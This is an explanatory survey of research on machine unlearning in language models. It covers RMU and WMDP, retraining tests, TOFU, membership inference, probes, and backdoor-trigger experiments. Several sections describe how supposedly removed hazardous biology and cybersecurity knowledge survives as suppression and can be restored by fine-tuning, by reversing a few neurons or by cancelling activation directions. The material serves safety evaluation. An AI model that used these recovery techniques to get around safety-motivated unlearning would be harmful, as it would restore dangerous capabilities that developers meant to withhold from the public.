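| Zephyr 7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 | 7.33 → 7.10 |
| Yi 34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 7.65 → 7.59 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 | 8.30 → 8.17 |

These results were far better than those of earlier methods. On Zephyr, the best of three earlier methods lowered the biology score only to 43.8%, and the model's MT-Bench score fell sharply to 1.43.

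Li and colleagues gave two reasons to think that RMU had done more than hide the answers. Probes trained on the unlearned models' activations did only slightly better than guessing. An automated search for adversarial prompts overcame the original Yi model's refusals in fewer than 50 steps, but the unlearned model still produced gibberish after 2,500 steps. However, that search used only one prompt from each subject. Li and colleagues also suggested that RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it", because it changes weights in only three layers. They reported that unlearning did not stop people from retraining a model with public weights to recover the lost knowledge.

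The scores in the table show that RMU stopped the models from choosing the correct multiple-choice answers. Later work found this to be weak evidence that the knowledge had been removed, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest.

### Retraining on facts that give no help

When Lynch and colleagues retrained the Harry Potter model, it was hard to tell whether the model had recovered its knowledge or learned it again. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) presents a retraining test that distinguishes the two.

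Their definition of removal uses the question of whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If a model has truly lost the answer (1948), its weights should be the same, apart from the randomness of training, as they would have been if the organization had been founded in 1949. Let Y be the correct answer, θ the trained weights and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. Removal then means

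I(U(θ); Y) = 0,

where I is mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity reveals about another. The definition applies only to answers that nobody could guess from general knowledge. Nobody can calculate this quantity directly for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it from the model's behavior.

To test whether unlearning removes information from a model's weights, researchers collect independent facts, so that knowing all but one gives no real help in guessing the last. They unlearn all the facts, split them at random into two groups, T and V, train the unlearned model on T, and test it on V. Learning when one treaty was signed doesn't reveal when an unrelated bridge opened, so training on T can't teach the model the answers to V. But this training can undo a general tendency to withhold or garble such answers. If accuracy on V rises well above guessing, the information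 must have come from the weights.

Deeb and Roger mainly tested Llama 3 8B, with four collections of facts:

- the years of major events in the twentieth century
- MMLU questions, grouped into broad subjects that share little information
- WMDP questions, after removing those that depended on the same information or tested a skill
- randomly chosen birth years for people with invented names, which the model learned by fine-tuning

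Each collection had five parts of 157 questions, four for T and one for V. Unlearning used plain statements of the facts, while retraining and testing used multiple-choice questions.

The three unlearning methods were RMU, gradient ascent with a retain loss, and training on random wrong answers. For the main results, Deeb and Roger limited the strength of unlearning so that accuracy on retained subjects fell by no more than 5%.

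### Why 88% recovery points to suppression

Deeb and Roger measured the result with a recovery rate:

recovery rate = (unlearned model's accuracy on V after retraining) / (original model's accuracy on V after the same retraining).

Giving both models the same retraining matters because practice with multiple-choice questions can raise a score without restoring knowledge. For the three collections the model had learned in pretraining, every method had a recovery rate of at least 88%.

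Suppose, hypothetically, that the original model scores 60% on V after retraining. At a recovery rate of 88%, the unlearned model would score about 53%. If unlearning had removed the facts, it would score around 25%, since T contains nothing about V. Practice with the format can't explain such a large difference, so most of the information must still have been in the weights.

Stronger unlearning did not solve the problem. On the historical years, Deeb and Roger increased RMU's strength until accuracy on the knowledge it was supposed to preserve had dropped to 25%, but the model still recovered much of its accuracy on the forgotten years after retraining. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* similarly reports that the probability of a harmful answer can keep falling after multiple-choice accuracy has reached the level of guessing,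 without the unlearning becoming more robust.

*Bitter lessons from distillation robustifies unlearning* offers an explanation. Most unlearning methods change the weights only slightly, so the structure that supports an ability stays in place. When training resumes, reconnecting that structure to the output takes a smaller change than rebuilding the ability from scratch.

For the invented birth years, RMU's recovery rate was still high, but the rate for the other two methods was below 35%. Their accuracy after retraining was therefore also below 35%, close to the 31.2% reached by a model that had never seen the birth years. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes, which unlearning can reverse. A method that works on invented people may therefore fail on biology learned in pretraining.

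### Knowledge hidden on purpose

A model could pass the retraining test while still containing the facts if each one were hidden separately, because recovering one fact would not help recover the others. To see how serious this weakness is, Deeb and Roger built a model that they knew contained hidden information. They taught it the birth years by training only the first half of its layers, then ran unlearning only on the second half, so the information in the first half had to survive. They also made the model keep the birth years of other invented people, so that unlearning could not simply suppress all birth years.

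Unlearning reduced accuracy on the targeted people to 35%, while accuracy on the others was 82%. After retraining on some of the targeted people, accuracy on the rest of them rose to 83%. The test can therefore detect fairly selective hiding of knowledge, at least in this artificial case.

The retraining test can only show that information is present. If accuracy stays low, the facts may be gone, or the retraining may have failed to recover them. Deeb and Roger therefore treat a low recovery rate as a stricter standard than earlier tests set, not as proof of removal.

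### What 23 unlearned models still preferred

Retraining shows that knowledge has survived in a model, but not how it was hidden. In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined the internals of publicly available models from which other researchers had tried to remove WMDP's cybersecurity material. They did this work through the Anthropic Fellows Program, and conclude that most of the methods they tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge instead of removing it. The figures below come from 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study.

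Shone and Dunlap scored 23 checkpoints (saved versions of a model) on 1,987 cybersecurity questions in two ways. The usual way is to show the model four options marked A to D and take the letter to which it gives the highest probability. To answer correctly, the model has to recognize the right option and connect it to its letter. The other way is to leave out the letters and compare the probabilities the model gives to the full text of each answer. If unlearning has damaged only the model's ability to connect answers to letters, it will fail the first test and pass the second.

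Some checkpoints scored close to 25% when they had to choose a letter. But when Shone and Dunlap ranked the full answers, 14 of the 23 checkpoints still put the right answer first on most of the questions the model had answered correctly before unlearning. Krishnan and colleagues' small models had shown a similar gap between answering questions and completing biographies.

Knowledge stayed hidden in the checkpoints in two broad ways. In some checkpoints, cybersecurity text disrupted the model's internal computation. Shone and Dunlap compare this to a backdoor, a hidden behavior that a particular input sets off. The methods that looked most successful on the letter test worked this way.

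With the other methods, which were gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and TAR (designed to withstand retraining), the model seemed to compute the right answer in its middle layers and then suppress it near the output. These methods amplified some neurons that are active on every kind of text, by 3 to 50 times for most methods and by hundreds of times for TAR.

Two experiments connected these mechanisms to the missing answers. In several checkpoints, returning a few dozen of the model's about 460,000 neurons to their state before unlearning made some of the suppressed answers rank first again. In checkpoints made with the K-FADE and CUT methods, unlearning had shifted the model's activations in one shared direction on cybersecurity questions. When Shone and Dunlap canceled that shift, the right answer ranked first on 72% to 84% of questions, up from 32% to 47%.

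The second experiment suggests that the count of 14 is too low. K-FADE and CUT initially ranked the right answer first on fewer than half of the questions, so their checkpoints were probably not among the 14, yet they still contained most of the answers. A model that fails the full-answer ranking may still contain the knowledge, suppressed at an earlier stage.

An earlier analysis, *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, describes RMU as filling the network with meaningless activity when it processes hazardous text. Clearing away this activity made the model mostly coherent again and restored a significant part of its hazardous knowledge, but not all of it. This is some evidence for a deeper effect, because the rest may have been removed. It may also have been hidden in some other way, and Deeb and Roger's high recovery rates for RMU make that more likely for much of it.

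### How far recovered scores overstate recovery

A recovery rate of 88% overstates how much of its knowledge a model regained, because the rate compares raw scores, which include lucky guesses. In the example above, a model that had lost everything would still have a recovery rate of 42%. The original model scored 35 points above guessing, and the retrained model, at about 53%, scored 28 points above. By that measure, 79% of the knowledge came back.

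The recovery rate also does not account for how far accuracy fell during unlearning. Training on random wrong answers reduced accuracy less than the other methods did, so its high recovery rate partly reflects knowledge the model still showed after unlearning.

Deeb and Roger's way of choosing settings also favors high scores. They tried six learning rates, checked accuracy after each of six passes through the data, and reported the best result on the test questions themselves. One model scored 31.2% on birth years it had never seen, which suggests how far luck and selection can lift a score above 25%. But the original model went through the same selection, which limits the effect on the ratio, and a lift of six points is much too small to bring an unlearned model close to its original accuracy.

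Leakage between T and V is harder to rule out here than for the birth years. Deeb and Roger could check the birth years on a model that had never seen them, but there is no comparable version of Llama 3 trained without WMDP's biology or twentieth-century history. Some questions may share information despite the filtering, in which case retraining on one would help the model answer another.

The full-answer ranking has a similar weakness. It covers questions that the model answered correctly before unlearning, and some of those correct answers may have come from clues in the wording. A model could keep preferring these answers without knowing any cybersecurity. More careful controls can separate some of these effects. *probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* studies six versions of Llama 3 8B that had unlearned WMDP's biology. The project fine-tunes these versions and the original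 model on the same unrelated material and compares the results. It also compares canceling a suspected direction in the activations with canceling random ones.

The more important objection is that recognizing the right answer among four choices is easier than producing it, and producing one fact is easier than guiding someone through a long project. Li and colleagues' warning that a high WMDP score doesn't make a model dangerous also applies to a score recovered by retraining. Deeb and Roger tested their models only on multiple-choice questions, so their results don't show that a retrained model could usefully help an attacker.

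These objections reduce how much recovery the tests can prove, but removal still doesn't explain the results well. A model that has lost a set of independent facts shouldn't return to nearly its original accuracy on them, however generous the scoring is.

### Methods built to resist retraining

Some researchers have tried to make unlearning survive further training. One approach treats retraining as a small change to the weights and looks for a solution that small changes can't undo. According to the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), NPO tends to leave a model in a sharp minimum of the loss, like the bottom of a narrow pit, where a slight movement of the weights is enough to reverse the unlearning. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) looks for a wider basin. Combined with unlearning, its objective has roughly the form

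minimize over θ: max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of ℓ_forget(θ + δ) + α · ℓ_retain(θ).

The inner step finds the change δ, no larger than ρ, that best restores the unwanted answers. The outer step then adjusts the weights θ so the forget loss stays low even after that change. According to the survey, NPO with SAM is about as robust as TAR and takes far less computation.

Later tests were less favorable. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) found that SAM reduced recovery only slightly and inconsistently, often while also reducing the model's general ability.

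CIR is more selective about what unlearning changes. A passage about a hazardous subject also activates representations that the model needs for grammar, ordinary science and much else. If unlearning disrupts these common representations, it damages other abilities, and later training on almost any text can repair the representations. CIR filters them out before it calculates the change to the weights, so the change mainly affects what is specific to the unwanted facts.

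*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* tested CIR on WMDP's biology and cybersecurity questions and on Deeb and Roger's historical years. Adding CIR to existing unlearning losses preserved more of the models' general ability and reduced how much knowledge they recovered after retraining, though they still recovered some. The paper also introduces MCU, which targets minor components, the directions that account for little of the variation in a model's activations. Combining CIR and MCU gave substantially lower accuracy after retraining than any other combination tested, and MCU's advantage held across two model architectures.

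Weight-space regularization is based on the idea that a model is harder to restore if its weights have moved far from their original values. WDR, one of the methods in Wybitul and colleagues' biology experiment, directly rewards this movement. But *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that the distance ‖θ_u − θ₀‖ between the unlearned and original weights can be misleading, because it measures how much the weights changed but not which ones. A large change to weights that the retained knowledge depends on can ruin the model, which may then score badly on hazardous questions even after retraining but would be useless. A smaller change concentrated on the weights most important to the forget set can be more robust.

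*Distance Is Not Enough* proposes the forget-retain alignment gap, a measure that is high when unlearning changes the weights that matter for the forget set but not those that matter for the retain set. Developers can calculate it without retraining the model, which would help them compare many candidates, since a proper retraining test requires a search over many settings.

A method that resists one kind of retraining may not resist another. Deeb and Roger examined RepNoise, which adds noise to a model's representations of harmful material to make them hard to restore. They searched learning rates and training lengths more extensively than they had for the other methods, and recovered as much accuracy as they got by fine-tuning the original model. They also note that TAR is vulnerable to forms of fine-tuning that train only a small number of weights. This is consistent with Shone and Dunlap's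 finding that TAR suppresses answers close to the output. Because a method can make retraining slower or more awkward without removing anything, a developer would need to see low recovery across a wide range of attacks before inferring that the knowledge had gone.

Suppression may still be enough when outsiders can't change the weights. *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* (2025) points out that retraining attacks are harder against a model available only through its provider's interface, especially if the provider restricts fine-tuning or monitors requests. Li and colleagues proposed unlearning mainly as protection for such models. Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone with modest computing resources can try to retrain the model, and the developer can't recall it.

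### Why biology is a hard case

Much of the biology in WMDP has legitimate uses. Research on viral vectors, for example, supports gene therapy, which treats disease by delivering genes into a patient's cells. The forget set for biology consisted of scientific papers, and papers on hazardous subjects also contain a great deal of ordinary biology, with no labels separating it from the hazardous material.

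Li and colleagues found that RMU preserved MMLU scores in college biology and college computer science but greatly reduced them in virology and computer security, the subjects closest to the targets. Ko and colleagues later found more damage of this kind by asking questions about adjacent knowledge.

Li and colleagues prepared a set of biology texts to use as retain data, but they found that RMU worked better when the retain data were clearly different from the forget set, because training on closely related text could restore the knowledge they were trying to remove. They therefore used general encyclopedia articles, which gave RMU little information about which biology to keep. A developer has to choose between retain data that risk restoring the hazardous knowledge and retain data that leave medicine and virology unprotected. Li and colleagues did not try to unlearn chemistry because they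 were unsure that the benefit would justify the loss of general ability.

Shared structure inside the network also makes hazardous knowledge harder to remove. A companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that raises the probability of "John" when the subject is either the password-cracking tool John the Ripper or the author of the fourth Gospel. Switching the neuron off to weaken the first association would also weaken the second. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a single fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. According to 新智元, 15 of the 18 facts they tested required changes to between 44 and 273 neurons. These examples don't come from biology, but fields that share many terms and concepts, such as virology and vaccine research, probably overlap more inside the network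 than password cracking and the Gospels do.

The retraining test is also hardest to use on this kind of knowledge, because it needs facts that don't help a model guess one another, and the facts of a science support one another. Deeb and Roger had to filter the WMDP questions for this reason. They say that the test doesn't cover capabilities such as programming, which they see no easy way to divide into independent parts. If a model relearned one area of biology and then did better on another, it might have recovered hidden knowledge or worked out the answers from what it had just been taught, and it is harder to tell which when the subject is more closely connected.

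The same connections create a risk for people who don't want to recover dangerous knowledge. *Distance Is Not Enough* treats training on retained data alone as one way to attack an unlearned model. A hospital that fine-tuned such a model on medical papers might therefore restore some of the removed biology knowledge by accident. The hospital would have little reason to test for this, and the developer would have tested the model only before the fine-tuning.

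Li and colleagues propose handling the overlap by giving different users different models. The public would use the unlearned version, while approved virologists and security professionals would access the original through the provider. The provider would have to verify these users' identities and intentions. It would also have to secure the original's weights, since that model would still contain all the hazardous knowledge.

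## Verifying removal with invented authors and planted data

Deeb and Roger had no version of Llama 3 trained without biology to compare with their retrained models. TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors that several earlier experiments used, allows this kind of comparison. A model learns about the authors only from a short round of fine-tuning, which researchers can repeat with some of the authors left out.

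### How TOFU measures forgetting

For *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors. A trial version with 50 authors was too predictable, with most birth years between 1970 and 1980 and book titles that kept repeating words such as "tides" and "whispers". A model might have guessed such details from its pretraining, so the researchers chose each author's birthplace, birth year, genre and parents' occupations in advance and took words for the titles from a list of real books.

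One model trains on all 4,000 question-answer pairs and then has to unlearn 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. A reference model starts from the same pretrained weights but trains only on the authors to be retained. For each question about a forgotten author, the benchmark calculates a truth ratio for both models:

R = (average of p(wrong answer)^(1/length)) / p(reworded correct answer)^(1/length).

The average covers five wrong answers in the same style as the correct one, and the exponent corrects for length. Maini and colleagues reword the correct answer because training raises the probability of the exact wording, which could hide how well the model has learned the fact itself. If the length-adjusted probability is 0.6 for the correct answer and averages 0.2 for the wrong ones, the ratio is 1/3. A model that was not trained on information about the author should assign similar probabilities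 to the correct and wrong answers, so its ratio should usually be closer to 1.

The two models' ratios form two distributions, which a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares. Let F_U(r) be the share of questions on which the unlearned model's ratio is at most r, and F_T(r) the same share for the reference model. The test finds the largest gap,

D = max over r of |F_U(r) − F_T(r)|.

Forget quality, on which SimNPO scored 0.99, is the test's p-value. It is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution.

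A model can fail by still preferring the correct answers or by avoiding them too strongly. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (Lizzo and Heck, 2026) reports a forget quality of about 10⁻¹⁵ for a Llama 3 model before unlearning and 10⁻²² after gradient ascent. Gradient ascent moved the model further from the reference and also destroyed its general ability.

A high p-value means only that the test found no clear difference, and small differences are harder to detect with fewer questions. With 40 questions about two authors, a gap of up to about 0.30 passes at the 0.05 level, the threshold Zhang and colleagues use. With 400 questions about 20 authors, the gap must stay below about 0.10. Lizzo and Heck use a stricter threshold of 0.1. The choice of questions also matters when deletion requests arrive one after another. *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning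 via Orthogonal Projections* (2026) computes forget quality over all the authors deleted so far, so a method scores lower if knowledge it deleted earlier returns.

### The same facts, asked differently

Forget quality measures forgetting only on the questions in the test. In Microsoft Research's *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (2026), standard tests suggested that models had forgotten information, but changed questions and strategic prompts suggested otherwise.

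Lizzo and Heck varied only the language, using a version of TOFU in English, Spanish, Italian, Hindi and Chinese. Bilingual reviewers had approved at least 93% of a sample of the translations. After unlearning in English, Llama 3 passed in English, Spanish, Italian and Hindi written in Latin letters, but failed in Hindi written in its own script. Unlearning in Hindi worked in Hindi but carried over inconsistently to the other languages. The researchers used a single unlearning method for these results because it was the only one of seven to pass the English test.

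Testing only one answer per question can also understate how often a model still produces the forgotten fact. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget? Hidden-State Leakage in Model Unlearning*, sampled 64 answers to each TOFU question from a small Llama model. (This is a different study from the similarly titled 2025 one on related facts.) On their measure of whether an answer contains the forgotten fact, NPO reduced the score from 26.7 to 18.6 for one answer and from 84.3 to 75.9 over 64 samples. After RMU, the score over 64 samples rose to 96.7. They report no score for a retrained model, and a model could guess the fact by chance in 64 attempts, so the figures don't show how much of the score comes from retained knowledge.

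Image classifiers have the same weakness. In *The Unseen Threat*, Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026) slightly altered pictures that classifiers were supposed to have forgotten. For more than 7% of the forgotten pictures, an unlearned classifier still recognized altered versions that a retrained one did not. Two models can therefore give the same outputs for every item in the forget set but different outputs for items very similar to those.

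### Why foundational knowledge has no reference model

Maini and colleagues deliberately left famous people out of TOFU. They question what it would mean for a model to forget a former US president or a pop star, and they expect most deletion requests to concern people who appear in only a few documents. TOFU simulates that situation, so passing it is little evidence that a method can remove knowledge that appears throughout the training data.

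A TOFU reference model requires only one more round of fine-tuning. A reference model that never learned that Montreal is in Canada would require pretraining from scratch, and the researchers would have to decide which texts that only imply the fact, such as histories of Quebec, to leave out. Each decision would produce a different reference model, and the same unlearned model might pass when compared with one and fail when compared with another. Training order, which already makes retrain equivalence ill-posed, would add further variation.

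WMDP therefore uses the 25% expected from guessing as its target. But a model that had never read about hazardous research would probably answer some of the questions from ordinary biology, so a score of 25% may mean that unlearning went too far. Researchers can't tell without such a model for comparison.

### Membership inference

Membership inference tries to determine whether a text was in a model's training data. One common version averages the log-probabilities of the least likely tokens in a passage, because a passage the model has trained on should contain fewer very unlikely tokens. The method's performance is usually reported as the chance that a text from the training data scores higher than one from outside it, so 50% is no better than guessing. After successful unlearning, the forgotten texts should score like texts the model never trained on.

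A very low membership score can reveal as much as a very high one. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) used gradient ascent on a Qwen model in response to six successive requests to forget mathematics problems. The membership score fell from 99.3% to 0.9%. If the test compared forgotten problems with unseen ones, as such tests usually do, an attacker could reverse it by picking the texts that seem least familiar to the model, and would be right 99.1% of the time.

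Membership inference is also weak on large language models. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (Goel, Ritter and Gurevych, 2026) cites earlier evidence that it sometimes does little better than guessing. RC Trust's *When language models remember too much* describes a lecture in which Ivan Habernal said, in relation to copyright, that membership inference can provide evidence, but not definitive proof, that a book was in the training data.

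Testing whether a model responds to a text as if it had never been trained on it also doesn't show whether foundational knowledge has been removed. A model could pass this test on a Montreal travel guide and still give Montreal's location correctly.

Membership inference can even harm people who ask for deletion. Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting by Rewriting*, deleted records exactly from simple classifiers that had overfitted their training data. An attacker who saw only the new classifier did no better than guessing. An attacker who also had the old classifier had a 95% chance of ranking a deleted record above one that had not been deleted when 250 records were deleted at once, and a 99.98% chance when only one was. Anyone who downloaded a model before an update would have both versions.

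### Planted data that should become undetectable

Another approach is to plant something in the training data that a model could not learn from any other source. In 2025, Martin Pawelczyk and colleagues proposed a test that adds random noise to some training examples and records it. If training has left a trace of the noise, the recorded values correlate with the model's gradients on those examples. After successful unlearning the correlation should disappear, because the model could not have learned the same random numbers from anything else in the data. The expected result is therefore known without a reference model.

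Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk (2026), in *Forget What Comes Next*, applied this test to seven unlearning methods on an OLMo 2 model. Only their method, PINT, made the noise undetectable while keeping most of the model's ability. They measured retained ability by dividing the original model's perplexity on clean text by the unlearned model's. PINT scored 91%, which means perplexity rose by about 10%. The best of the other methods scored 63%, a rise of about 59%.

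PINT tries to make the model's activations before each token of the forgotten text statistically independent of that token. It measures their dependence with the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which is zero when they are independent. Let M be the share of tokens in the forgotten text that the model predicts correctly, and M₀ the share it would get right if each correct token were swapped for a random one from that text. Shkabrii and colleagues proved that

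M − M₀ ≤ C · √HSIC,

where C depends on how abruptly the model's predictions change as its activations change. Reducing HSIC limits how much of the text the model can reproduce, provided that C doesn't grow to compensate, and in their experiments it never canceled the reduction.

Meeting the bound requires removing more than retraining would. On TOFU, M₀ is only about 1%, but a model trained without any data on an author would still predict that "a" often follows "his father was". Complete independence would remove that grammatical knowledge along with the facts. At high strength, PINT's answers about forgotten authors do become less fluent.

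Invented data can also test whether a method removes some facts while keeping closely related ones. Shkabrii and colleagues taught a small Llama model the occupations and university majors of 1,024 invented people, then made it forget the occupations of 256 of them. Each person had one of eight occupations, so guessing would give 12.5% accuracy. RMU and PINT both brought accuracy on the forgotten occupations close to that level, but RMU reduced accuracy on the majors from 99% to 19%, while PINT kept it at 97%.

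Random noise, however, is very unlike foundational knowledge, because nothing else implies it and the model has no other use for it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues ran a planted-data experiment that comes closer. They stamped a trigger on 1% of the photographs used to train an image classifier and gave those photographs a false label, so that the classifier would assign this label whenever the trigger appeared. They then assumed that a defender had found only 10% of the altered photographs. After retraining without those, the trigger still worked 76% to 100% of the time, depending on its type, because the remaining altered photographs taught the classifier to respond to it, just as other texts would fill in for the Montreal travel guide.

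An edit that took less compute appeared to work much better. It removed from one layer the directions that best separated the known altered photographs from clean ones, and the trigger's success rate fell to between 1.5% and 7.8%. But when the edit was to the last layer, one training step on 120 clean photographs and 8 altered ones brought the rate back to between 76% and 100%. The same step raised the rate to only 1% to 2% in a classifier that had never learned the trigger. When the edit was to a middle layer, the rate took five steps to recover.

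### Why output scores cannot prove forgetting

The edited classifier would have passed any test that checked only its answers. Bhattacharjee and colleagues proved that this problem affects every score calculated from outputs. If f is the original model and g is any model that does well on such a score, one can build a third model that computes everything g computes and everything f computed in its hidden layers, but connects f's part to the output with weights of zero. The new model gives the same answers as g to every input, so it gets the same score, yet it still contains all of the original model's internal features.

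A classifier has one output unit for each category. Deleting the unit for the digit 3 makes the classifier unable to answer "3" but leaves every hidden layer unchanged. In an experiment with handwritten digits, almost all of 14 unlearning methods reduced accuracy on the forgotten digit to 0.6% or less, and so did deleting the unit, so the output scores could not be used to rank them.

The researchers then trained simple classifiers, called probes, on each network's hidden layers and compared the results with those for five networks retrained without the digit. They needed this comparison because a probe can still pick out a 3 in a network that has never seen one, since a 3 shares some curves with an 8 and some with a 5. None of the approximate methods matched the retrained networks on every probe. Gradient methods left the digit easier to relearn than retraining did, while edits that removed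 directions erased more than retraining did.

Probing only one layer isn't enough either. After one of these edits, a probe at the edited layer explained 1.4% of the variation between the forgotten digit and the others, but a probe one layer later explained 46%. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' proof also applies to language models, but they didn't test any, so their experiments don't show how often unlearning hides knowledge in them.

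### Reading the hidden layers

Earlier work on classifiers supports the same conclusion. In *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) found that many unlearning methods mainly misalign the last layer with the features before it, and that simple probes on those features could recover nearly the original accuracy. Researchers have since measured similar leftover information in language models.

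Goel and colleagues expressed it in bits. Let Y be a yes-or-no label for whether a question belongs to the forget set, B the original model's activations and U the unlearned model's activations. The information that each contains about Y splits into two parts:

I(Y; B) = lost + shared

I(Y; U) = new + shared.

"Lost" information is in the original model only, "new" information is in the unlearned model only, and "shared" information is in both. The researchers treat the shared part as knowledge that survived. To estimate it, they train one probe on each model's last hidden layer and require the two probes to give matching predictions. The table shows their results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on TOFU.

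| Method | Forget quality | Lost (bits) | Shared (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.55 | 0.22 | 0.41 |
| Gradient difference | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| NPO | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.26 |
| SimNPO | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.14 |
| RMU | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.08 |
| Retrained model | 1.00 | – | 0.002 |

Every method passed the forget-quality test, but gradient ascent left about 200 times as much shared information as retraining did. The methods ranked in the same order on Gemma and Qwen models. Shared information was also better than membership inference at predicting which models were vulnerable to two attacks. When the attack was fine-tuning on harmless examples, shared information had correlations of 0.60 to 0.71 with the attack's success, compared with 0.39 to 0.51 for membership inference.

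The exact numbers are less reliable. Every method started from the same original model, so the lost and shared parts should add up to the same total, I(Y; B), but in the table that total is 0.63 bits for gradient ascent and 0.89 for RMU. The forget quality of 0.55 for gradient ascent is also far above the 10⁻²² that Lizzo and Heck report, perhaps because of a smaller forget set or gentler settings. The label records only whether a question is about a forgotten author, so even 0.41 bits doesn't mean that a probe could extract the author's birthplace.

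Goel and colleagues also had the model decline to answer when both of their probes classified a question, with high confidence, as being about a forgotten author. This raised RMU's forget quality from 0.72 to 0.83 and reduced general ability slightly, from 0.51 to 0.49. However, one probe uses the original model's activations, so the provider would have to keep running that model, which still contains the data.

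### How a model can hold what it never reveals

Reisizadeh and colleagues explain how information can be present in a language model's last hidden layer without affecting its answers. The output layer turns the activations into a score for every token in the vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the probabilities. In a vocabulary of two tokens, for example, scores of 2 and 1 give probabilities of 73% and 27%, and so do scores of 7 and 6. If moving the activations in some direction raises all the scores equally, the model can store information along that direction without changing its answers.

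In their theorem, S is the sensitive fact, and μ is the average position along such a direction for a given value of S. The positions also vary randomly, with variance τ². Let ε measure how far the direction is from raising all scores equally. Then

I(S; output | context) ≤ ε² · Var(μ)

and

I(S; activations) ≥ ½ · log(1 + N(μ)/τ²),

where N(μ) measures how widely the values of μ are spread. If ε is zero, the output reveals nothing. But if N(μ) is 15 times τ², the activations still contain at least two bits (with logarithms to base 2), enough to choose between four equally likely answers. Unlearning can reduce ε by changing only the output layer, which has no effect on the second bound.

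The theorem assumes that the activations vary randomly in a way that doesn't depend on the prompt, but in an ordinary language model the preceding text determines them completely. The theorem therefore shows that a model can store information its output doesn't reveal, but it can't be used to predict how much information a particular unlearned model retains.

To measure how much the hidden layers still revealed, the researchers trained a new output layer on each hidden layer of the unlearned models, using 80% of the questions and answers in the forget set, and tested it on the other 20%. On one question about a BBC news article, the correct answer was 2005. Models unlearned with NPO and SimNPO answered 2004 and 2000, but new output layers trained a few layers below the top answered 2005 for both. Hidden layers revealed more than the output for nearly all the methods tested on TOFU, and the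 later hidden layers did so for every method tested on questions about the news articles.

These results also cast doubt on RMU's good score in Goel and colleagues' audit. On WMDP's biology questions, RMU had the lowest multiple-choice accuracy, at 31.2%, compared with 41.6% for SimNPO and 42.5% for NPO. But it leaked considerably more when the new output layers generated written answers. The two studies used different data and measured different things. RMU scrambles activations, which might make them differ from the original model's while leaving the answers readable.

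Reisizadeh and colleagues also built a method, PARS, that trains against such probes while it unlearns. On the news articles, a short retraining on part of the forget set raised the score for reproducing the text from 0.9 to 26.8 with PARS, and from 0 to 41.3 with a method that uses sharpness-aware minimization. PARS's score after retraining was therefore 35% lower, although their introduction gives the figure as 61%. SimNPO's score rose to 78.9, above the original model's 56.3, so some of the increase must have come from new learning.

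### Reversible and irreversible forgetting

Xu, Liu and colleagues call forgetting reversible if brief retraining restores the original performance, and irreversible if it doesn't. They compared six unlearning methods on Yi 6B, using scientific abstracts and computer code. The table shows their results for gradient ascent. Before unlearning, accuracy was 78.9% on the forget set and 65.5% on the retain set.

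| Requests and learning rate | Forget set, unlearned | Forget set, retrained | Retain set, unlearned | Retain set, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 request, 0.000005 | 60.3% | 76.9% | 50.9% | 65.5% |
| 100 requests, 0.000003 | 16.8% | 80.8% | 14.4% | 65.2% |
| 100 requests, 0.00003 | 0.0% | 2.1% | 0.0% | 1.8% |

After 100 requests at the lower learning rate, the model seemed to have lost nearly everything, but a short retraining restored almost all of it. At ten times that rate, the loss was permanent. Before retraining, both models scored so low that accuracy alone barely distinguished them. Comparing their hidden layers did reveal the difference, because the activations kept much the same structure when forgetting was reversible but drifted far from that structure when it was permanent.

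Recovery on the forget set proves little by itself, since the retraining can include that same text. Deeb and Roger's test avoids this problem by retraining on other facts. Recovery on the retain set is better evidence. After the single request, the researchers retrained the model only on the forget set, yet its accuracy on the retained text returned exactly to its original level. Unlearning must have suppressed the model's knowledge of the retained text without removing it.

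The permanent loss is no more encouraging, because the model also lost performance on the retain set. Xu, Liu and colleagues use a stricter definition for desirable irreversible forgetting, which requires the loss to be confined to the forget set, and none of their results for Yi meets it.

### Readable knowledge and usable knowledge

A probe can sometimes find information that the model itself never uses. Probes are trained models, and a flexible one may learn much of the task itself. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' trigger experiment, training a new output layer on the edited classifier's features made one type of trigger work 100% of the time, but the same procedure reached 58% on a classifier that had never learned the trigger. For the other two types, the comparison figures were below 3%, so the evidence that the edited classifier retained the trigger is much stronger.

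This objection also applies to the new output layers in Reisizadeh and colleagues' study. The researchers trained the layers on most of the questions about 20 TOFU authors, then tested them on the remaining questions about the same authors. Someone who learns an author's birthplace and genre can better guess the author's language or prizes. Running the same procedure on the retrained reference model would show how much of the score comes from such guesses.

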